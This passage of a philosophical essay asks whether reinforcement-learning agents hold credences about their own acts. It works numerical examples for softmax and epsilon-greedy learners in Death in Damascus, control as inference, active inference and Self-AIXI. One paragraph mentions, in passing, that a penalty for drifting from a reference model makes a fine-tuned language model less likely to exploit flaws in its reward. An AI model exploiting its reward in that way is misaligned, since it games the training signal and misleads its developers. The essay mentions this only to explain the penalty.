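As the temperature falls towards zero, the resting point moves to 2/3. At a temperature of 1 the agent rests at 0.571 and earns 0.735, at 0.1 it earns 0.686, and in the limit it earns 0.667. Designers usually lower the temperature so that a learner can make better use of what it has learned, but here that reduces its reward. In their own Damascus game, Bell and colleagues found that softmax agents reliably reached the ratifiable policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough. Their theorem doesn't cover policy-gradient learners, but in this example the rule in the previous section also drives p towards 2/3, because on average it raises the preference for whichever city gives more reward.

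An ε-greedy learner never settles, because it never mixes its acts in the required proportion. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent estimates each city's value by averaging all the rewards it has received there. When Aleppo looks better, the agent goes there with probability 0.9, and the average reward is 0.2 in Aleppo and 0.9 in Damascus. When Damascus looks better, the average reward is 1.8 in Aleppo and 0.1 in Damascus. The city that looks better always gives the lower average reward, so the agent keeps switching. Its long-run frequencies still converge. In either phase, Aleppo contributes 0.18 per round (0.9 × 0.2 or 0.1 × 1.8) and Damascus contributes 0.09. The two estimates are therefore equal only when the agent has visited Aleppo twice as often as Damascus, and the switching keeps it at that ratio. The agent goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time but averages only 0.27 per round, because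 in either phase Death's draw matches the agent's city 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Softmax agents can also fail to settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. But they also construct a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act with equal probability, and whenever a softmax agent gets close to that policy, its rewards push it towards less equal probabilities.

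An agent that attaches values to whole policies can do better. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built one that computes the expected reward of each policy in a finite list, picks the best and draws an act from it. In Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, it took one box whenever the predictor was accurate enough to make that worthwhile, and they report optimal results for Death in Damascus too. They gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. In the Aleppo example, such an agent would choose p = 1/2. Here p describes the option the agent is evaluating, as it does on the view that the softmax agent chooses a mixture rather than an act. So the agent need not have a credence about which city it will choose while it compares policies.

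Researchers on *performative* reinforcement learning, where deploying a policy changes the environment, make a similar distinction. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates, which in the Aleppo example again means p = 2/3. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods repeatedly retrained the policy, holding the environment fixed each time, and so aimed for stable policies instead of optimal ones. Mandal cites newer algorithms that converge to the optimum, but only under extra assumptions about the environment or the form of the policy.

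### A man who deliberates his way to two-thirds

Here, unlike in the earlier two-act example, the values depend on the probabilities, so a deliberator's credences can settle well away from 0 and 1. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, which Joyce and Arntzenius also use, the man in the story goes through a process like the learner's before he makes any journey.

He starts with a credence in each option. Since he thinks Death has foreseen his choice, he treats his leaning as evidence about where Death will be. If he is 0.6 confident that he will go to Aleppo, and Death is as likely to be there as he is, he should be 0.6 confident that Death will be in Aleppo. With the payoffs above, Aleppo is then worth 0.8 to him and Damascus 0.6. *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), an online simulator, uses one of Skyrms's rules for the next step. The man averages the two values, weighting them by his present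 credences. If an option's value exceeds that average, he adds the excess to his credence in that option. He then rescales the credences so that they sum to 1. With the simulator's setting for how quickly he moves at 1, his credence in Aleppo goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.63, then 0.644, and approaches 2/3. He has no reason to change his mind at 2/3, because the options are tied there.

The three philosophers disagree about whether the man must deliberate until the options balance. Joyce holds that a rational agent uses all the free information available, and deliberation keeps producing more until they do, so only the man's final assessments should guide him. Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent is always in equilibrium. Armendt thinks that causal decision theory gives good advice at every stage, based on the man's beliefs at that point, and that he may reasonably act early if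 deliberating further has a drawback. Once the man reaches the tie, Armendt advises him to just pick. The learner can't do this, because if it broke the tie with a fair coin, its policy would be p = 1/2, and the reward for Aleppo would again be twice the reward for Damascus.

The man and the learner reach the same number in different ways. The man's credence about his act changes his credence about where Death will be, which changes what he thinks Aleppo is worth. The learner doesn't represent Death, but its action probability changes where Death goes, which changes the rewards and so its estimates. The ε-greedy learner goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, even though no number in its program has to equal 2/3.

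### What this means for the third test

The third test was whether an act probability enters the evaluation of the present options. Here it does, because changing p changes the value of going to Aleppo now. Spohn's complaint that such probabilities are idle therefore does not apply to this agent, though it did apply to the softmax agent of the previous section.

This isn't enough to make p a credence, because many features of an agent can affect its rewards in this way. If drivers gave more room to red cars, the value that a driverless car learned for overtaking would depend on its paint, but its paint isn't a belief. In the Death example, only Death forecasts what the agent will do, so any credence of 2/3 that the agent will go to Aleppo would be Death's.

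An act's probability can affect what the act is worth without entering the agent's evaluation of it, as a sudden change of policy shows. Suppose the learner has settled at a temperature of 0.1, and we then raise the temperature to 1. The probability of Aleppo drops at once from 0.647 to 0.515, and the true value of going there rises from 0.707 to 0.970. The learner's estimate stays at 0.707 until new rewards arrive. If the man in the story became less confident that he would go to Aleppo, he would revise its value immediately, because he computes that value from his credence. An act probability can therefore matter to the present choice without being a credence, because it sets what the options are worth and has shaped the estimates that guide the choice.

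### Do the estimates contain a belief about the agent's acts?

One could look for an act credence in the learner's estimates instead of its policy. A settled estimate of 2/3 for Aleppo, where escaping gives a reward of 2, implies a one-third chance that Death is in Damascus. Since Death copies the policy, it also implies that the agent goes to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The estimates guide the agent's choices as such a belief would, and on Ramsey's view a belief just is something a person is prepared to act on.

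Before the learner settles, though, this decoding gives strange results. Estimates of 0.8 and 0.6 both imply that the agent goes to Aleppo with probability 0.6, while its policy sends it there with probability 0.881. If it has visited each city once and escaped both times, its estimates may be 2 and 1. The first estimate implies that it never goes to Aleppo, and the second that it always does. A defender of the decoding could answer that beginners often have inconsistent beliefs, and that the estimates eventually become accurate.

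The more serious problem is that the learner could reach the same estimates in a world where they carry no information about the agent's acts. Suppose Death ignores the policy and goes to Aleppo with a fixed probability of 2/3. Both cities then give an average reward of 2/3, and the learner ends up with exactly the same estimates. Death is in Aleppo equally often in both worlds, so if the estimates amount to an implicit belief about anything beyond reward, it is a belief about Death. To turn it into a credence about its own journeys, the agent would also have to represent that Death copies its policy, and a learner that stores only one value for each city cannot represent that.

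## Agents whose policy is computed as a probabilistic inference

We can explain the learners in the last two sections without crediting them with beliefs about their own acts. But in two other lines of research, researchers describe action probabilities as beliefs. *Control as inference* treats choosing an act as inferring which act an agent probably took, given that it succeeded. *Active inference*, which Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed as a theory of the brain, holds that an agent infers which course of action it is following. Researchers still use this vocabulary. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a controller that has "prior beliefs" over its possible acts and computes a "posterior belief" about them. If researchers mean this literally, they are deliberately building agents that violate the no-act-credence thesis.

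### Assuming success and working backwards

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine 2018) gives the standard derivation. It takes a model of situations and acts, adds an artificial yes-or-no variable for whether a step succeeded, and sets the probability of success equal to the exponential of the reward. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this without affecting the result. In the earlier example, the agent's values of 1 for a and 0 for b become 0 and −1, so success is certain after a and has probability 0.368 after b.

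The agent starts with a prior probability P for each act, supposes that it has succeeded, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(a | success) = P(a) exp(Q(a)) / Σ P(x) exp(Q(x)), where the sum runs over all available acts x.

With a prior of 0.5 for each act, the posterior for a is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.368) = 0.731, which is its softmax probability. In a task with several steps, the calculation starts at the last step and works backwards. For each act at each step, it finds the probability that this step and all later ones will succeed if the agent performs that act. The logarithm of that probability is used as the act's value.

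No success has occurred when the agent makes this calculation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it "computation, not statistical inference". Levine notes that one can delete the success variables, write the exponential of the reward directly into the model, and get the same answers.

Treating the supposed success as ordinary evidence can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a safe act always has a reward of 0, while a risky one has a reward of 1 half the time and −9 the other half, for an average of −4. The formula weights the risky act by the average of exp(1) and exp(−9), which is 1.359, and the safe act by exp(0), which is 1. The agent therefore takes the risk with probability 0.576. Given success, the agent is also almost certain that the risk would pay off, so the inference has changed its beliefs about the world as well as its choice of act. Levine corrects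 this by holding fixed the probabilities of how the world responds and letting only the action probabilities change. The probability of taking the risk then falls to 0.018.

This correction makes the same exception as Joyce, who thinks that an agent may fit only its beliefs about its own decisions to its preferences. Joyce makes the exception because such beliefs are self-fulfilling, whereas in the engineering case it holds because the policy is the only part of the model that the agent controls. That is also a reason to regard the action probabilities as a decision.

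### A prior that changes the choice

A uniform prior has no effect on the answer. But if the prior for a, the better act, is only 0.1, the weights are 0.1 × 2.718 = 0.272 for a and 0.9 for b. The posterior for a is then 0.272/1.172 = 0.232, so the agent will do the worse act about three times in four.

An onlooker could reason this way without error. If he knows that someone does a one time in ten and learns that she succeeded, he should be 0.232 confident that she did a. The agent uses that number as its probability of doing a now, which looks like reasoning "I am unlikely to do a, so I should mostly do b". Joyce calls such reasoning always fallacious. But the formula keeps act probabilities out of the calculation of expected value, as Joyce requires, because the value of a is 1 whatever the prior is. The prior affects the choice later, when the agent turns values into action probabilities.

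The posterior can also be understood as the policy with the highest expected reward after subtracting a penalty for departing from the prior P. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) shows that the objective behind the formula includes this penalty, called action divergence. For a policy π, the penalty is the sum over acts x of π(x) ln(π(x)/P(x)).

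| Probability of a | Expected reward | Cost of departing from the prior | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the prior) | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.159 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 1.129 | −0.398 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.303 | −1.303 |

An agent subject to this penalty is right to choose a with probability 0.232. Levine also points out that one can always move a non-uniform prior into the reward. Adding the logarithm of each action's prior probability to its reward gives −1.303 for a and −0.105 for b, and a uniform prior with those rewards also yields 0.232. We therefore can't tell from the agent's choices whether it began with a low expectation of doing a or dislikes a.

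Whether the agent commits Joyce's fallacy depends on where the prior comes from and why it should count. If a designer chose it as a default policy because untested behaviour is risky, the penalty for departing from it has a justification unrelated to prediction. If the prior is a tally of the agent's past acts, and matching that tally does the agent no good, Joyce's complaint is correct, since the agent would be less likely to choose an act merely because it has seldom chosen it before.

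Even so, "always" may be too strong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who enjoys acting contrary to predictions about himself. Expecting to do something gives him a proper reason not to do it, because the expectation affects how much he will enjoy the act. But the value of Bob's act depends on the prediction, whereas in the formula the prior lowers the chance of act a without changing the act's value.

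The influence of a low prior fades if the agent keeps deliberating. If it takes 0.232 as its new prior and applies the formula again, the probability of a rises to 0.451. Further repetitions raise it to 0.691, then 0.858, and it approaches 1, much as credences do in Skyrms's model. Only a prior of 0 has a permanent effect, since no finite reward can raise it. Levi allows an option to have probability 0 and remain a serious possibility, but an agent using this formula can never choose such an option.

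Developers who fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning often impose a penalty of the same form for departing from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β), where β sets the size of the penalty. If the reference model gives probability 0.1 to a response with reward 1 and 0.9 to a response with reward 0, a β of 1 gives the better response 0.232 and a β of 0.1 gives it more than 0.999. The penalty helps to keep the text fluent and makes the model less likely to exploit flaws in the reward, whether or not the reference probabilities are anyone's expectation of what the tuned model will write.

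### What this agent would bet

The penalty for departing from the prior also changes what the agent would pay for a ticket on its own act. Levi's diner would pay up to the full stake, because she can make certain of ordering the red without penalty. The agent with a prior of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.303 if it makes certain of a. Suppose it decides whether to buy or sell the ticket by comparing the best net results it can achieve with and without the trade. If the ticket pays 0.01, the agent will buy at up to 23.3 per cent of the stake and sell at 23.1 per cent or more. As the stake shrinks, both prices converge on 23.2 per cent, the posterior probability of a, whereas Spohn expected small stakes to produce a rate of 0 or 1. With a stake of 1, the ticket itself alters the policy, and the agent buys at up to 0.335 and sells at 0.159 or more.

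At small stakes, this agent's posterior passes the fourth test (whether an act probability matches a betting rate). Its prior passes the third (whether a probability affects the present choice). Neither number responds to evidence about what the agent will do. As with the softmax agent, a faulty random-number generator would leave both unchanged, and the agent would keep betting at 0.232. On Ramsey's view of belief, 0.232 is arguably a credence, but an agent that cannot correct it is hardly predicting anything.

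### Credences about which act is best

Some agents do choose on the basis of genuine uncertainty. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) uses an agent's uncertainty about its environment to calculate the posterior probability that the optimal policy would lead to each combination of situation and act. Thompson sampling, a much older method, uses a similar idea. In 1933, William Thompson considered how to test two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. He proposed giving the first drug to a proportion P of the next patients, where P is the probability that it is the better drug.

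Suppose that P is 0.7 and a program prescribes the first drug with that probability. The 0.7 is then both the probability of an act and a credence that responds to evidence. But the credence is about the drug, so a run of bad results in patients who took the drug would lower it, while evidence about how often the program prescribes the drug would not.

Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, extend the method to sequences of decisions and treat the agent's acts as random variables. They then need a special rule for acts the agent has already performed. The program would certainly prescribe the first drug if it knew that drug was better, and never if it knew it was worse. If it treated its own prescription of that drug as ordinary evidence, its credence that the drug was better would jump from 0.7 to 1 before any patient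 had responded. Ortega and Braun therefore classify past acts as interventions, which carry information about the environment only through their effects, and write that the agent "cannot be surprised about his own actions".

### Inferring one's own plan

Active inference builds goals into the agent's model of the world instead of using the success variable. As Millidge and colleagues explain, the model includes a prior that favours the observations the agent prefers. The literature mostly uses "policy" for a fixed sequence of acts, called a plan here. The agent gives each plan a score called its *expected free energy*, which is low if the plan is expected to produce preferred or informative observations. The probability of a plan is then proportional to its prior times the exponential of minus its score. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue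 that AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment, can also be described as minimising expected free energy.

*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) uses a T-shaped maze in which a simulated agent can go left, go right or consult a cue, and may find cheese or get a shock. Suppose its preferred distribution gives cheese 0.9 and a shock 0.1, and the cue has made it 0.9 confident that the cheese is on the left and the shock on the right. If it goes left, it expects exactly the preferred distribution, so the score is 0. If it goes right, it expects the two probabilities reversed, and the score is 1.758. With equal priors, the probability of the plan "left" is 1/(1 + e^−1.758) = 0.853.

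Because its preferences are stated as a distribution, the agent would slightly favour the left arm, which has a one-in-ten chance of a shock, over a third arm certain to contain cheese, which would score 0.105. This is odd, but the theory can explain it as curiosity, since going left also reveals where the cheese was. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) questions whether preferences should be expressed this way, since control as inference needs no desired distribution over outcomes.

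The 0.853 looks like an act credence, and proponents have described it as one. In a 2022 textbook, Thomas Parr and colleagues call an agent's liking for one plan over another "simply a belief about what it expects to do". According to *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), an agent's internal states encode its beliefs about policies and are distinct from the states through which it acts. Unlike the bare softmax formula, the theory therefore separates the probability from the act, as the first test requires.

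### Is it a belief, a desire or an intention?

Critics have long doubted that predictions alone could move an agent, since one that only wanted its predictions to come true could sit in a dark room and correctly predict darkness. One reply gives the agent *optimistic priors*. It expects a full stomach and doesn't revise that expectation when it grows hungry, so it can correct the error only by leaving the room to eat. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, call such priors self-fulfilling prophecies. They resemble Joyce's self-fulfilling beliefs, except that Joyce's deliberator adjusts her confidence as she compares her options, while the optimistic agent has its expectation before it considers any.

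The philosopher Colin Klein objects that these expectations have to be both fixed and revisable. An agent might expect, for example, to drink water when it is thirsty. If long periods of thirst could count as evidence against this expectation, the agent might drop it instead of looking for water. But the agent ought to drop it on learning that the water is contaminated. Writing every such exception into the prior would take an implausibly long list of conditions.

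Junker and colleagues answer that newer versions of the theory, which score plans by expected free energy, effectively include desires, though not under that name. In their example, an agent prefers to see red but is in surroundings that are entirely blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red, because the model stores expectations and preferences separately and updates them by different rules. Wilson and colleagues likewise identify the agent's beliefs with its probabilities for hidden states and model parameters, and its desires with its preferred observations. Selecting a plan is a further step that combines beliefs and desires. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (2023) reserves "intentional" for planning directed at intended states, so in its terms an intention concerns the goal, and the distribution over plans remains a belief.

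The technical meaning of "belief" does not settle whether this is right because, as Junker and colleagues point out, a belief in this literature is any probability distribution over states. In the ordinary sense, a belief that does not match the world should change, while an unfulfilled intention calls for a change in the world. Junker and colleagues doubt that distributions over plans are always beliefs in the ordinary sense, since these distributions depend on what the agent prefers. Liu and Price use the same contrast to explain why Ramsey would not count an intention as a partial belief. By this standard, the 0.853 in the maze is mostly an intention. If the agent went right, the figure would be at fault only if it had failed to control the act.

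The probability the agent assigns to a plan can behave like a belief in one respect. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* describes choosing a plan as an inference to the one that "best explains current and future observations". In a scheme that takes this literally, what the agent has already seen counts as evidence about which plan it is following. Suppose the agent has started to move, can still enter either arm, and glimpses a wall it would be nine times as likely to see if it were heading right. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability of "left" from 0.853 to 0.392. This probability passes the first three tests, because it concerns a plan the agent could still abandon, responds to evidence about the agent's own conduct, and changes what the agent does next. The fourth test has no clear answer, because the theory gives the agent no reward to stake, and a prize could only be one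 more preferred observation.

But the agent will now probably continue to the right, where it expects a shock, because it seems to be heading there. Joyce rejects this reasoning. A designer could prevent it with Ortega and Braun's rule, by treating the choice of plan as an intervention. The agent would then learn where it is from a glimpse of the wall, without becoming more likely to go right. The probability of "left" would again depend only on what the agent prefers and expects of the maze, and calling it a belief about what the agent will do would add nothing to calling it a policy.

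## Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions

Self-AIXI is a theoretical agent that learns from the record of its own acts to predict what it will do next. A run of wrong predictions is evidence that its forecasts are bad, so it has reason to revise them. Most of the agents in the previous sections would have no reason to revise their action probabilities on seeing what they had done.

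Self-AIXI is a variant of AIXI, the idealised learner that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior probability for every computable environment, usually with more weight on the simpler ones, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations and rewards arrive. Before each act it works through everything that could follow, assumes that it will take the best act at every later step, and picks the act with the highest expected total reward. No computer could do this exactly. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but does not think of himself as part of the game. AIXI has no beliefs about its own acts that it could get wrong, because it works out its later acts by planning and needs no probability for the present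 one.

Planning of this kind is wasteful because AIXI has to start again after every observation. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero save some of the work by training a network to predict the moves that their search will favour. Self-AIXI, the agent described in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023), takes this idea further. It optimises only its present act and relies on a prediction of its own later acts.

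### Two mixtures and a rule of choice

Self-AIXI has a *mixture* over environments, which is an average of their predictions weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. It also has a separate mixture over policies that it may be running. Let h be the history so far, a an act and e the observation and reward that follow. The two mixtures are

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) ν(e | h, a), where the sum runs over environments ν, and

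ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) π(a | h), where the sum runs over policies π.

The mixture ζ is a self-model that gives a probability for each act the agent might take now. After acting, the agent multiplies each policy's weight by π(a | h)/ζ(a | h), so a policy gains weight if it gave the act a higher probability than ζ did. The agent updates the environments' weights in the same way when it receives the percept e.

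Suppose Self-AIXI can go left (L) or right (R) and considers only two policies, *careful* and *careless*, with a weight of 0.5 each. The careful policy takes L with probability 0.9 and the careless one with probability 0.1, so ζ gives L a probability of 0.5. If the agent takes L, the weight of the careful policy rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.9.

An onlooker would learn about the agent in just this way. Ortega and Braun's agent, by contrast, treats its past acts as interventions and "cannot be surprised" by them. Self-AIXI can be surprised by its own act, but the surprise tells it nothing about its environment, because Self-AIXI treats the policy and the environment as independent. (Agents that predict both in one model drop this assumption.)

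To choose an act, Self-AIXI computes a value for each one:

Q(h, a) = Σ Σ ω(π | h) w(ν | h) Q(π, ν, h, a), where the sums run over policies and environments.

Here Q(π, ν, h, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes act a now and then follows policy π in environment ν. The agent takes the act with the highest Q.

### Which predictions affect the choice

Suppose R gives a certain reward of 0.6, while L leads to a later choice between an act worth 1 and an act worth 0. The agent knows these rewards, and we ignore delay. AIXI assumes that it will take the better act later, so it values L at 1 and chooses L.

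Self-AIXI values L at the probability its self-model gives to choosing well later. If that probability is 0.5, the agent takes R, and if it is 0.8, the agent takes L. The probability the self-model gives to taking L *now* makes no difference, because Q(π, ν, h, L) is the value of what follows once L has been taken, so it doesn't depend on π's probability of taking L now.

The formula builds in Spohn's claim that act probabilities play no role in choice. It also follows Levi's distinction between present and later acts, since Self-AIXI uses its predictions of later acts to evaluate L and ignores its prediction of the present one. Joyce's principle of evidential autonomy describes the same arrangement.

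But the agent does have the prediction. In the example with two policies, the 0.5 for L is a state of the agent, separate from the maximisation that selects the act. It responds to evidence about what the agent does and concerns the act the agent is now choosing, so it passes the first two tests more clearly than any probability in the earlier cases. Self-AIXI's forecaster is also harder to dismiss as an outside adviser than Siri in Liu and Price's example, because the agent needs the forecaster to evaluate L.

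Bets show how present acts differ from later ones. Suppose the self-model assigns probability 0.3 to taking L now and 0.8 to choosing well afterwards, and someone offers the agent a ticket that pays 1 if it takes L. If the agent decides on the ticket and the act together, its best option at any price below 1 is to buy the ticket and take L. Its betting rate on L is therefore 1, as Levi calculated, although its self-model assigns L a probability of 0.3.

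Now suppose the agent must decide about the ticket one step earlier. Taking L is then a later act, so the agent predicts it. If the self-model gives L a probability of 0.3 with or without the ticket, refusing is worth 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66, and buying at price P is worth 0.3 × 1.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 − P = 0.96 − P. The agent therefore buys below 0.3, and a similar calculation shows that it sells above 0.3. Its betting rate equals its credence, as Ramsey's view requires. Once it holds the ticket, it compares 1.8 for taking L with 0.6 for not taking it, and is certain to take L. The forecast of 0.3 was therefore poor, but it was still a forecast, because it affected what the agent was willing to pay.

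After the agent acts, the probability it gave to that act is the divisor in the update, so it helps to determine how much the agent's beliefs about itself change. This probability doesn't affect the choice being made at the time, but it affects later choices through what the agent learns, so it is not idle in the way Spohn supposed.

### Treating the present act as evidence about later ones

The formula for Q evaluates L using the policies' weights from before the agent acts, but if the agent took L, it would update those weights before making its later choice. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point this out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They think the formula is probably a mistake, since it conflicts with the rest of the 2023 paper, and they define Self-AIXI so that the weights include the update on the act being considered.

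The correction can reverse the choice. Suppose the careful policy takes L with probability 0.9 and later chooses well with probability 0.9, while the careless policy does each with probability 0.1. With equal weights on the two policies, the original formula gives a probability of 0.5 for choosing well, so the agent takes R. In the corrected version, taking L would raise the weight of the careful policy to 0.9, so the probability of choosing well after L is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the agent takes L.

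In decision theory's terms, the corrected agent is evidential, because it counts taking L as evidence that it is the kind of agent that will choose well. The original formula makes it causal. The corrected agent's update divides by the probability of the present act, but the result depends only on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities of taking L. If the careful policy took L with probability 0.09 and the careless one with probability 0.01, the self-model would give L a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.5, but taking L would still raise the weight of the careful policy to 0.9, and L would still be worth 0.82. So even for the evidential agent, the overall credence in L does not affect the comparison, unless it is 0, when the update is undefined.

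The example also raises a problem for the strong thesis. An agent that gives a credence of one half to each policy, and knows how often each takes L, is committed by the rules of probability to a credence of 0.5 that it will take L now. It can avoid this only by giving up its credences about which policy it is running, and its predictions of its later acts depend on those. So the strong thesis seems to forbid something Levi allows. A defender could reply that the agent needs only *conditional* credences: 0.9 in the careful policy if it takes L, and 0.1 if it takes R. These are enough to evaluate both acts without implying a credence in either. The reply works, but the agent would have to suspend its opinion of itself before every act and restore it afterwards. Hájek objects to this kind of gap, while Liu and Price consider it ordinary. Self-AIXI has no such gaps, and this does it no obvious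 harm.

### Nearly certain, with every act still in the comparison

Levi's argument that the rule of choice would become empty assumes the agent is certain it will take its best option. Self-AIXI comes close to this certainty. Catt and colleagues prove that if the agent's true policy is in its mixture, its self-model's predictions converge on what it actually does. When one act is clearly best, the probability it assigns to that act therefore approaches 1.

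For example, suppose the agent chooses between L and R many times, and its self-model treats the choices like tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at the start. After n choices of L in a row, the self-model's probability of another L is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.9 after 8 choices and 0.99 after 98. If the agent learns after 98 choices that R is worth 0.9 this time, while L is still worth 0.8, it takes R, even though its self-model gave R a probability of 0.01. It can do so because the program maximises over a fixed list of actions, and the self-model cannot remove any of them.

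R is also still an option in Levi's sense, which requires only that R be a serious possibility, and an act with a probability of 0.01 is one. Self-AIXI will never rule R out if its mixture includes at least one policy that always gives R some probability, however small that policy's weight becomes. Self-AIXI therefore satisfies the weak thesis but violates the strong one. Levi could fairly say that his argument needs full certainty, which this agent never reaches.

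The two versions of the formula have different consequences if the self-model gives R a probability of exactly 0. The original formula still assigns R a value of 0.9, and the agent takes it. This agrees with Hieronymi, who thinks that one can be certain what one will do and still have a decision to make. But the next update would then divide by zero, so the agent could not learn from having taken R. The corrected formula cannot evaluate R, because it would have to update on an event of probability 0. For an agent that uses this formula, certainty removes an option, as Levi said it would.

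Something like vacuity does appear as the self-model improves. Catt and colleagues show that choosing the act with the highest Q is always at least as good as letting the self-model choose, and that the advantage shrinks to zero. When L is worth 0.8, R is worth 0.6 and the self-model gives L a probability of 0.3, following the self-model is worth 0.66, so maximising gains 0.14. When the probability of L is 0.99, the gain is 0.002. An experienced agent could almost skip comparing Q values and do what it expects to do. But that expectation is good only because the agent maximised on all the earlier occasions, and the example in which R is worth 0.9 shows that following it would go wrong as soon as the payoffs changed.

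### Can the agent's own policy be in its mixture?

Catt and colleagues' main theorem is that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI. As the agent gains experience, the expected gap between the value of its policy and the best achievable value, both judged by the mixture over environments, goes to zero, whichever environment in the mixture is the true one. The first of the proof's two assumptions is that the agent's own policy is in its mixture over policies.

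It is hard to ensure that the mixture includes the agent's own policy. A mixture over all computable policies can't be computed exactly, so an agent that uses it to maximise value may not have a computable policy, and its policy may therefore be missing from the mixture. Adding the policy changes the mixture's predictions and so the agent's value estimates, which may in turn change the policy. Catt and colleagues left open which sets of policies avoid this problem.

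Game theorists know a version of it as the *grain of truth* problem. Each player should give some probability to the strategies the others really use, but those strategies depend on the players' predictions of one another. Consider a program that asks whether it will take L with a probability above one half, and then takes R if the answer is yes and L if it is no. Any fixed answer is wrong. (An agent that tries to prove what it will do from its own source code meets a similar obstacle.)

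A *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probabilities of programs' outputs, avoids the contradiction. The programs may themselves consult the oracle, and when a probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random. For the contrary program, it answers yes half the time, so the program takes L with probability one half, and the answers are consistent. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) showed that for every environment in a wide class defined with such an oracle, a program that consults the oracle can follow an optimal policy. Wyeth and colleagues extended the method to Self-AIXI and constructed versions whose policies do lie in their own mixtures. They also showed that an ordinary computer can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, although it can't determine how close it has come.

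The policies this solution yields are random in general, since the oracle's random answers can settle ties. If two acts are exactly tied, an accurate self-model will not approach certainty in either. Its credence in each act should instead approach the probability that the oracle's answers lead to that act.

### A pessimist that never finds out

The second assumption is a condition that Catt and colleagues call *sensible off-policy*. Roughly, it limits how much further the agent can fall short of optimal performance after acts it does not take than after acts it does. They conjectured that the condition holds except in exotic cases.

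Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, disproved the conjecture. They proved that for some environment and some way of weighting policies and environments by simplicity, Self-AIXI never comes to match AIXI, even though its mixture includes its own policy. Their proof adapts earlier work on *dogmatic beliefs*, which are priors that keep an agent from ever taking the actions that would correct them.

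The choice between L and R shows how this can happen. Suppose the self-model gives a probability of 0.5 to choosing well after L. The agent then expects 0.5 from L, so it takes R, which earns 0.6, and never reaches the later choice. If it did, it would compare 1 with 0 and take the 1 every time, so the self-model is badly wrong. More experience does not correct the error, because a policy that would choose well after L and one that would choose badly predict exactly the same record if both always take R. The self-model becomes almost perfect at predicting what the agent actually does, but the agent keeps taking R when it could have had 1.

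Planning two steps ahead would solve the problem in this example, since the agent would then see that it would take the 1. But the theorem of Meulemans and colleagues covers agents that plan any fixed number of steps ahead, and we can change the example so that the deciding choice comes after those steps.

The agent is in the same position as Vavova's runner, who harms herself if she treats her own resolve as a lottery. The harm comes from predicting a later act, which the no-act-credence thesis permits. The agent's forecast of its present act is accurate and has no effect. On this evidence, a designer who worries about self-prediction in artificial agents has more reason to worry about predictions of later acts, which Levi allowed, than about predictions of present ones.

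Kim and Lee (2026) solve the problem in *A Model-Free Universal AI* by adding ε-greedy exploration, or occasional random acts, to Self-AIXI. They prove that the agent then comes close to the best achievable value without the sensible off-policy condition, though they still assume that its policy is in its mixture. How close depends on how often it explores. In the example, a random choice will sooner or later take the agent to L, where it will nearly always choose well. If its self-model of the later choice also starts like a coin of unknown bias, a single good choice raises the probability from one half to two-thirds, which is above 0.6, so the agent takes L from then on. A self-model that starts as if it had already been trained on 100 such choices, half of them good, would need 26 good choices in a row to pass 0.6.

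Exploration also limits the agent's certainty about its own acts. If it has two available acts and chooses at random one time in ten, it takes the better one with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. Its self-model will learn these probabilities from its own behavior, and its credence in its present act will then match the chance of that act. The softmax agent lacked this forecast.

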